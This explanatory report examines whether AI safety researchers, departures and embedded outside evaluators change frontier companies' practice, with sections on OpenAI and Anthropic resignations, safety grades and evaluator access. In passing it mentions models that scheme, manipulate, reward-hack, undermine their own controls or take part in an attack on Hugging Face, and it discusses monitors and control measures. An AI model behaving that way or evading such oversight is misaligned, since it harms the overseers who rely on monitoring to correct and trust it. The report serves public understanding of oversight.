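The team never received the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, Fortune reported in May 2024, and the company's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more. Staff were also unsure how OpenAI meant to calculate the 20%. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise in full, the team's share would have shrunk as the company's computing power grew, because the 20% referred to the 2023 total. If that total doubled three times, the same amount would be 2.5% of the new total.

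Sutskever and Leike announced they were leaving days after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Leike criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety and joined Anthropic two weeks later. OpenAI dissolved their team and moved its remaining members to other groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over alignment research, also left for Anthropic in August, although he said OpenAI's leaders had supported the work. Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that by then the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had fallen from about 30 to 16.

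OpenAI rushed the tests of GPT-4o and refused the Superalignment team computing power while that team still existed, so the researchers' later departure didn't cause either decision. According to Leike, the researchers left because of how the company was behaving.

A change in leadership may explain both the rushed tests and the departures. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal and then regretted it, also lost his board seat, so by the time of the GPT-4o launch the team was less well represented in the company's leadership than when it started.

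After the departures, OpenAI strengthened its oversight on paper. Two weeks after Leike left, it created the Safety and Security Committee, and in September 2024 it removed Altman from the committee and gave it the power to delay releases. The embarrassment of losing well-known researchers may have helped bring about the committee, but it didn't lead to more time for tests, and some testers were still short of time in April 2025.

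Anthropic gained researchers and published nearly twice as much safety research in 2025 as in 2024, while OpenAI published less. The new arrivals explain only part of the increase, because Anthropic was growing fast anyway. They also didn't prevent the company from weakening its pause commitment in 2026. Researchers who change employers seem to find it easier to continue their research than to bring strict rules with them.

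### What the data on moves can show

The best-known figures on who moves where come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers. In its 2025 report, engineers at OpenAI were eight times more likely to leave for Anthropic than engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. For DeepMind the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it had hired over the previous two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta.

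These numbers cover engineers in general, not safety staff specifically, so a person who builds chat features counts as much as one who studies deception. The ratios also don't show how many people moved, since eight departures and one arrival give the same ratio as 800 departures and 100 arrivals.

Company size also affects the ratios if they compare numbers of people. Suppose OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, and 2% of each company's engineers moved to the other every year. OpenAI would lose three engineers for every one it gained, even though neither company was more attractive. Size is unlikely to explain a ratio of eight, but it could explain a good part of DeepMind's ratio of 11, because DeepMind is a much larger organisation.

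The figures also don't show why people moved. Safety appears to have attracted some of the engineers, but Nolan also mentions Anthropic's flexible working, the freedom it gives researchers and Claude's popularity with programmers. Google DeepMind reportedly makes some researchers wait six to 12 months on full pay before they can join a rival, which delays moves and makes a single year's data less reliable.

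Nobody seems to have published comparable data on safety researchers alone. Kokotajlo's count comes closest, and it covers one company in one year. The alternative is to list the moves that became public:

| Person | Left | Work there | Next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Led alignment research | Anthropic |
| John Schulman | OpenAI, August 2024 | Led alignment research after Leike | Anthropic, later Thinking Machines |
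| Andrea Vallone | OpenAI, late 2025 | Led research on how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress | Anthropic |
| Dylan Scandinaro | Anthropic, early 2026 | AI safety | OpenAI, as head of preparedness |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Led research on safeguards | Planned to study poetry |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, August 2026 | Safety research | METR |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, by September 2026 | Research scientist | Independent safety research |
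| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | Said he was leaving the industry |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, by October 2026 | Led the writing of safety reports | Not known |

The table lists people whom journalists noticed, so it can't show how common such cases are. It does suggest a change in where departing safety researchers go. Until January 2026, unhappy safety staff at OpenAI could move to Anthropic and stay close to a frontier model. None of the last five people in the table is known to have joined another frontier developer, and three of them left Anthropic.

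### The departures of 2026

Several people left AI companies in February. Sharma wrote in a farewell letter that "the world is in peril" and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI and explained why in a New York Times essay criticising its move into advertising. 10News' *AI safety shake-up* linked these exits to a wider worry that commercial pressure was starting to outweigh long-term safety.

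In the same month OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team of six or seven people. Despite the name, the team's job was to explain the company's mission to employees and the public, so closing it probably had little effect on tests of dangerous capabilities. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, stayed on as chief futurist.

Team names are generally a poor guide to a company's safety staffing. OpenAI has closed its Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment teams, but in mid-2026 it still listed eight safety subteams and projects. A reorganisation can hide a cut or move the same people closer to the models, and outsiders can't tell which has happened without headcounts from before and after.

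Sharma's resignation shows how easily a before-and-after comparison can mislead. Anthropic's weaker scaling policy took effect two weeks after he left, but Holden Karnofsky had been working on it at the company since the previous year, and a large policy change takes longer than two weeks to write. The timing therefore doesn't show that Anthropic relaxed its rules because Sharma had gone.

Coxon's resignation in September drew far more attention. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He accused OpenAI and Anthropic of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that staff at OpenAI hadn't absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic had, but believed they had to reach superintelligence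 first because no rival would be as responsible.

Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, so he was not a safety researcher by the definition used here. He had been at Anthropic for only four months and gave up equity that would have vested two months later, which makes it hard to accuse him of seeking publicity for the company. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. His complaint was about where the pressure to stay ahead would lead. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reports that he called the safety work inadequate to that pressure rather than fake.

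His resignation is therefore good evidence of what some insiders fear, but weak evidence that Anthropic had broken its own rules. It is perhaps more telling that two safety leaders who still worked there publicly agreed with him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Both statements appear in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026).

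Hubinger and Marks work at the developer with the most safety research and the best safety grade. If they are right, a company can employ many experts who are worried about a technology and still build it.

Benton, whom Hubinger had managed, left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before writing *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He argues that competition pushes every frontier developer to spend too little on safety, and that Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck. He says he chose METR because outsiders can't see what is happening at the frontier. He writes that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out. He wants companies to report near misses as well as incidents, and to let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum standards.

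International Business Times reported in *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) that Engels made a similar move from Google DeepMind. Robinson's criticism was more about daily practice. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (October 2026), he called OpenAI's culture "broken", and the company replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to. Whether these researchers did more good inside or outside is a separate ethical question. Most of them left too recently for anyone to see what changed afterwards, so their departures are hard to use as a test of proximity.

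### Did safety grades follow the staff?

The AI Safety Index now has enough editions for a rough comparison over time. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, OpenAI slipped from a C+ to a C, Meta rose from a D to a D+, and xAI fell from a D to an F. Anthropic stayed at C+ and Google DeepMind at C. The underlying scores, from the Future of Life Institute, are more informative than the letters:

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest change | Known changes in safety staff between the last two editions |
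|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | −0.01 | Vallone joined, Sharma and Scandinaro left |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | −0.03 | Vallone left, Scandinaro joined, Mission Alignment closed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | −0.07 | None known |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 | Unclear |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 | None known |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 | None known |
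| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 | Began recruiting for its safety team |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 | None known |

OpenAI's grade fell because its score dropped by 0.03, which took it across a grade boundary. That was a smaller loss than the average of 0.24 at the four companies with no known change in safety staff. xAI's score fell a lot, but DeepSeek's fell slightly more, and nothing suggests that DeepSeek lost safety researchers. DeepSeek's score had risen by 0.65 in the previous edition. Low-scoring companies seem able to gain or lose half a point without any change in staff.

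The method also changed between the two editions. The Institute added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use. Two reviewers left the panel and one joined. xAI answered the Institute's survey in 2025 but not in 2026, and Meta did the reverse. Returning the survey counts towards the Information Sharing grade, which fell from a C to a D for xAI and rose from a D− to a D+ for Meta. Part of the apparent change in safety may therefore reflect which companies returned the survey.

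Governance grades have a different problem because a dismissal can lower them directly. When that happens, the grade isn't independent of the dismissal it is being compared with. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's governance grade fell from C+ to C, and that reviewers cited its alleged firing of Ryan Beiermeister as a sign that its treatment of whistleblowers didn't match its policy.

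In December 2024, after the departures from OpenAI, the first Index gave both OpenAI and Google DeepMind a D+, according to United Nations University's summary. Google DeepMind's safety team had grown by more than a third that year, while OpenAI had lost about half of its researchers on artificial general intelligence. OpenAI has scored higher than Google DeepMind in all three editions since, the opposite of what we would expect if headcount drove the grades.

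No grades exist from before the departures, and the early editions used different indicators, so the grades don't prove that the researchers who left were unimportant. OpenAI may have had enough staff left to run and publish the tests that graders reward. The work it lost could have been on longer-term problems, where every company's grades are poor.

At Meta and xAI, both safety staffing and safety practice seem to depend on the leadership. Meta put its AI work under a new Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, in mid-2025. Its director of alignment, Summer Yue, had worked with him at Scale AI. A fuller safety framework followed in 2026 as legal deadlines approached. At xAI, Musk kept the safety team tiny and released Grok 4 without a safety report. Neither case shows a group of safety researchers arriving or leaving and practice changing afterwards.

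### Speaking out together

Employees have also tried to influence their companies without leaving. An early attempt was the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed in June 2024. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to give staff an anonymous way to report risks. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

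Two years later, signing had become much more respectable. *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, 12 days after the break-in at Hugging Face became public. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and political tools to control the pace of automated AI development. As The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, it doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause.

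A copy of the list from the first day, which akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved, has 1,134 signatures:

| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The others include people at Thinking Machines, Microsoft and Amazon, so at most a handful can have come from xAI. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

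The order of the four companies matches their order in the Index. This is consistent with concern about safety going along with better practice, but signing takes little effort, and the four companies differ greatly in size. Google has far more employees than Anthropic, and a much smaller share of them work on frontier models.

Most of the signers can't be safety researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for 1,054 signatures, while Olson's broad count found only about 373 safety workers at four companies, including those three. Even if all 373 had signed, nearly two-thirds of these signatures would have come from other people. The list includes recruiters, salespeople and many engineers. At least nine signers at Meta have job titles in alignment, safety testing, interpretability or preparedness for severe risks, so the 2025 survey's estimate of five safety researchers there is now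 too low.

Leaders at the labs also signed the statement, including Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of safety. thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduced a statement from OpenAI agreeing that the world might one day need to slow AI down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman said he had discussed the need for a slowdown. Executives could easily support the employees' statement because it asked the government to act first. By early September, OpenAI was training a model much more powerful than Astra. Coxon and Engels had both signed, and within about six weeks both had announced that they were leaving.

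### What did the companies concede?

The clearest concession came in 2024 and concerned former employees' freedom to criticise the company. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, or risk losing equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from their promises. The complaint almost certainly led to the change, because OpenAI had no other reason to act that week. The change still mattered in 2026, when Coxon criticised the company while he owned OpenAI equity. Under the old terms, he might have kept quiet.

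More recent concessions have been political. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of elite researchers who publicly challenge their executives, especially at OpenAI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, cancelled a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some of the researchers had criticised. OpenAI also supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. Researchers and other employees say they helped move the company away from resisting regulation.

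OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company debates a lot internally but bases its policy positions on what it sees in its own technology. People close to the companies added that executives were responding to public anger and safety incidents, and wanted to shape rules they now considered inevitable. All of this was happening at once. Brockman's cancelled donation is the easiest to connect to the researchers, because they had objected to that group specifically. The bills are harder to connect to them because they had many other supporters.

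The evidence on training is weaker still. Nolan describes the summer's training pauses as partly a response to the concerns behind the July statement, but the companies did not give that reason. Politicians acknowledged the employees more readily. Representative Josh Gottheimer endorsed the July statement within a week and called for mandatory rules, according to his office's *STATEMENT* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders responded to Coxon by promising a bill to pause AI development.

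Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must take safety and regulation seriously to keep them. Their skills in building models give them bargaining power when they threaten to leave. A safety researcher whose resignation would not slow the next model has less bargaining power, unless colleagues who work on capabilities agree. OpenAI dismissed three safety staff the day before Curi's article appeared, which suggests that such researchers can be vulnerable.

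The same pressure can work against people who want more oversight. When OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he came back. The threat succeeded, and most of the directors who had tried to hold him to account lost their seats.

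## Does it matter whether the safety researchers are independent of the company?

Independence has clearly affected what the public learns, but there is little sign so far that it has affected what companies do. In November 2026, evaluators who had worked inside Anthropic published a less reassuring account of its progress than the company had given in August. But Anthropic's staff had already written much the same in private, and no outside evaluator is known to have the power to stop a model. Studies of hospitals and banks suggest that employees can prevent harm too, if someone with power has to listen to them.

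### Employees, visitors and embedded evaluators

Until 2026, outsiders usually tested frontier models as visitors. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. Outside teams tested GPT-5 for scheming, hacking and the ability to plan laboratory work, among other things. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a month-long pilot, described in the nonprofit's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

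Many outside testers see a model only shortly before its public release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests this late couldn't have caught the Hugging Face attack. Many risks also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. Testers who see only the model can't check those procedures. Apollo therefore wants embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

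| | Employee | Visiting tester | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Usually the widest, including colleagues' everyday conversations | Selected models or documents | Internal models, records and staff, within agreed limits |
| Pay | Salary and often shares | Varies, sometimes only free use of the models | None for METR at Anthropic or Transluce at OpenAI, but Anthropic pays Accenture |
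| Right to publish | Usually needs the company's permission | Depends on the agreement | Own report, after the company's redactions |
| Power to stop a model | A few senior people | None known | None known |

Employees see more than anyone outside the company, but they are also less free to talk about it. They can lose their jobs, as METR's contact at OpenAI did in October. A company can't fire an outside evaluator in the same way, but it can end their access.

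### Six METR staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun doing so with a team from METR.

The team has six people, who have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment. METR publishes its own findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but the company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was redacted. Сизов (2026) describes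 these terms in a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. METR has similar access but less authority. A bank examiner represents a government agency that can order the bank to change, whereas METR has only the rights Anthropic agreed to give it.

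Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter in addition to access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face is itself in early talks to become one of Anthropic's evaluators.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman made a similar promise of employee-like access in September. The programme that OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, is narrower. It involves METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire:

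| Assessor | Subject | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment and controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task properly) | Six weeks from early December |
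| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some published |

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work.

Transluce has published its terms in detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff have access to models' raw reasoning, many records of past training and tests, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on any request for more access. It also sees the report before publication and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to that of an employee.

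Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models. This is a serious gap, because most of the activity in the Hugging Face attack came from a model that OpenAI hadn't released. If Transluce found something similar, it could tell OpenAI but not the public. However, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay releases, will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes to it directly.

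Apollo has a different restriction, quoted by Mowshowitz, that it can't publish what it learns from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a team switched off a monitor for a week. If the records show this, Apollo can report it. If they don't and OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't pass on what the engineer said.

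Apollo's staff will find it hard to talk with OpenAI employees, because they must involve the company before any substantive discussion with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said employees help evaluators find their blind spots. OpenAI replied in the same article that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

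### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR published its first major result from the Anthropic arrangement on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before the October announcement. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

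METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

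METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, though it is very unsure. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration.

The speed of AI progress matters for safety because testing takes time. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If its models improve twice as fast, each report has to cover as much progress as used to take six to 12 months.

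### What Anthropic had told the public

Anthropic acknowledged in its public August risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version that METR could also read, Anthropic was much less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. Brinsa (2026) reports these details in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*.

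The public wording was accurate as a best guess but misleading about how close that guess was to the threshold. Readers will probably take "not yet" to mean there was some distance left, but the best guess of 1.97 is only 1.5% below the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

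This is the best example so far of what independence adds. Anthropic's employees had already written that the factor might exceed two, but METR could tell people outside the company.

### What Anthropic redacted

Readers still can't check most of the reasoning. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, since any competitor could use a detailed account of how to speed up AI research. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and noted that much of the redacted material had more than one plausible interpretation.

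In the visiting pilot earlier in the year, by contrast, METR reported no redactions important to its conclusions except those it explicitly noted. The subjects were different, and the speed of research is especially sensitive. But evaluators with deeper access will tend to see more secrets, so they may learn more but be less able to share the evidence for their conclusions. Their independence then matters more, because the public has to rely on their judgement.

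### Did any company decision change?

Outside reviewers have changed what Anthropic writes. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the company's February argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey. METR objected that the sample was too small and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it based this on other evidence and judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It expected the company to revise the public report.

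A more important change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment. In an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The timing suggests METR may have had some influence, but Anthropic also had a legal duty to inform investors before its stock market debut.

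Later that month Anthropic postponed the training of its next model. No public evidence connects the postponement to METR's findings. Amodei had already named the acceleration as his first concern in September, before METR had finished, so he might well have made the same decision without any outsiders present.

So far, no company is publicly known to have held back a model because of an embedded evaluator's finding. The programmes are only weeks or months old, and OpenAI's assessors have barely started, so it is too early to conclude much from this. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluation may achieve little if findings have little influence on decisions. Transluce plans to publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI approved or refused. A similar list of safety recommendations, with the company's response to each, would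 show much more clearly whether evaluators make a difference.

### How independent is METR?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and close personal ties to the industry, and because Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works at Constellation, the Berkeley centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR. METR also helped to invent the kind of safety policy it now checks.

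These are good reasons for concern, but METR has published two unflattering reviews of Anthropic's risk reports this year, which a captured reviewer probably wouldn't have done. Outsiders can't see whether METR softened anything, though its admission about editing the Hugging Face report suggests it might have. METR depends on companies for access even when it takes no money from them.

A more obvious problem arises when the company pays its evaluators. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) supports that view with a two-year experiment on 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each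 plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then polluted less.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from the source of the money. A smoke reading is also much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceptive.

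### Evidence from hospitals, banks and nuclear plants

Older industries have tested both in-house safety staff and resident outsiders. Hospitals provide good evidence for in-house staff. In the 1970s, the US Centers for Disease Control ran a large study, SENIC, to find out whether infection-control programmes worked. *The Efficacy of Infection Surveillance and Control Programs in Preventing Nosocomial Infections in US Hospitals* (Haley, Culver and colleagues, 1985) reports the study's comparison of infection rates in 338 hospitals in 1970 and 1975–76, which allowed for differences between the hospitals and their patients.

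The most effective programmes reduced infections by 32%, while rates rose by 18% in hospitals without an effective programme. The successful hospitals had at least one infection-control nurse per 250 beds and a trained infection-control doctor, and they reported infection rates to their surgeons, whose habits had to change. The nurses were ordinary hospital employees. Hospitals could see whether their programmes were working because infections were common, at about 2 million a year nationally. The main reason for caution is that AI developers can't learn in this way from catastrophes that haven't happened.

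The standing of safety staff seems to matter in banks. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer was a top executive whose pay was closer to the chief executive's. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares fell less on the worst 5% of trading days.

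Cautious banks may both promote their risk managers and lend more carefully, so the promotions may not be the cause of the careful lending. The same problem arises with AI founders' values. Bank risk managers also had decades of data on bad loans, while AI safety staff have no comparable record, so even senior staff may find it hard to prove that a model is too dangerous.

There is also evidence that outsiders are more effective when they work nearby. *Hub-and-Spoke Regulation and Bank Leverage* (Gopalan, Kalda and Manela, 2021) found that after a US bank regulator closed some of its field offices, the banks those offices had supervised paid out more cash, borrowed more and became more likely to fail than similar banks. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020) found that the largest banks in each Federal Reserve district, which get extra attention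 from supervisors, had safer loans than similar banks elsewhere but didn't grow more slowly or earn less. Both papers studied supervisors with legal powers, which METR and the other AI evaluators lack.

Closeness can also weaken bank supervisors. In a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the finance professor David Beim quoted a supervisor who saw "capture" set in within three weeks on the job.

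Inspectors stationed at a nuclear plant can still miss serious damage. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant, including Davis-Besse in Ohio. In March 2002, workers there discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining. Inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not recognised what they meant, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004). The commission's staff had also considered ordering the plant to shut down by the end of 2001, but let it run until February 2002.

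One near miss isn't enough to estimate how many problems resident inspectors catch. Nuclear inspectors also check plants against detailed technical standards, and AI evaluators have hardly any. That probably makes missed warnings more likely in AI.

### The White House deadline

The US government now wants frontier developers to have both insiders and outsiders. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced dates for commitments that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had made in a September accord. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

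| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce how and when it will introduce technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt basic internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors check its compliance | 31 January 2027 |

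The controls should, among other things, prevent models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways, The Jerusalem Post reports.

The commitments are voluntary and set no deadline for auditors to finish their work, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract. None of the five commits companies to publishing an audit. If companies choose and pay their own auditors, they will recreate the conflict of interest that the Gujarat experiment was designed to remove. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI already presents its four pilots as part of fulfilling the accord.

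The deadline should make the most difference at SpaceX, whose AI unit, the former xAI, has had hardly any safety researchers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI already have large teams and outside evaluators. If SpaceX starts to test its models more thoroughly in 2027, that would be some of the best evidence yet that safety staff change a company's practice. It would not show whether employees or outsiders caused the change, because the company is due to get both by the same day.

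## Do countries and cities with many safety researchers do better?

Companies in countries with many safety researchers score higher on the AI Safety Index on average, but companies in the same metropolitan area can differ by more than the national averages do. American companies average 1.78 and Chinese ones 0.74, a gap of about one point. Anthropic and xAI both work in the San Francisco Bay Area, and their scores are two points apart.

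### Where safety researchers work

The 2025 field survey doesn't sort its organisations by city, but most of them have one main office. Adding up its 620 technical safety workers by headquarters gives a rough map:

| Area | Technical safety workers | Largest employers in the survey | Companies in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | About 260 | Anthropic, METR, Goodfire | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, xAI |
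| London | About 120 | UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research | Google DeepMind |
| Montreal | 10 | LawZero | None |
| Beijing | 10 | A group at Peking University | Z.ai |
| Shanghai | None listed | – | None |
| Paris | None listed | – | Mistral |

The other two Chinese companies in the Index, Alibaba and DeepSeek, are in Hangzhou, where the survey also lists nobody.

About two in five of the workers in the survey are in the Bay Area and one in five are in London. This split is approximate because Google DeepMind's safety team has people in both places. Montreal's figure is certainly too low, because the survey leaves out Mila, the city's large AI institute, and counts David Krueger's group of 15 under Cambridge, although Krueger now works in Montreal.

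Montreal's role looks much bigger in counts of conference papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2019 to 2026, and found 2,328 on AI safety. Montreal's Mila led 46 of them, compared with 48 for MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers, and 42 for Google DeepMind. The method favoured Mila, so Mila's lead over Google DeepMind may not be real. Only 150 of the 954 safety papers from 2026 that were checked had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, so a map of safety organisations misses most of the people who write such papers.

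*AI safety*, a data page from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, has the widest count of safety articles, covering those in English. Between 2019 and 2024, authors in the United States contributed to 11,829 articles, authors in China to 6,772, Britain 2,471, Canada 1,486 and France 1,159. The United States, Britain and Canada each have about 35 articles per million people, compared with 17 in France and 5 in China.

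This count uses a much looser definition of safety than the Future of Life Institute's tally. It includes 125 articles from Alibaba, one more than from Meta, while the Institute found only four relevant publications from Alibaba. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the observatory's top ten companies.

### Why the counts miss Chinese groups

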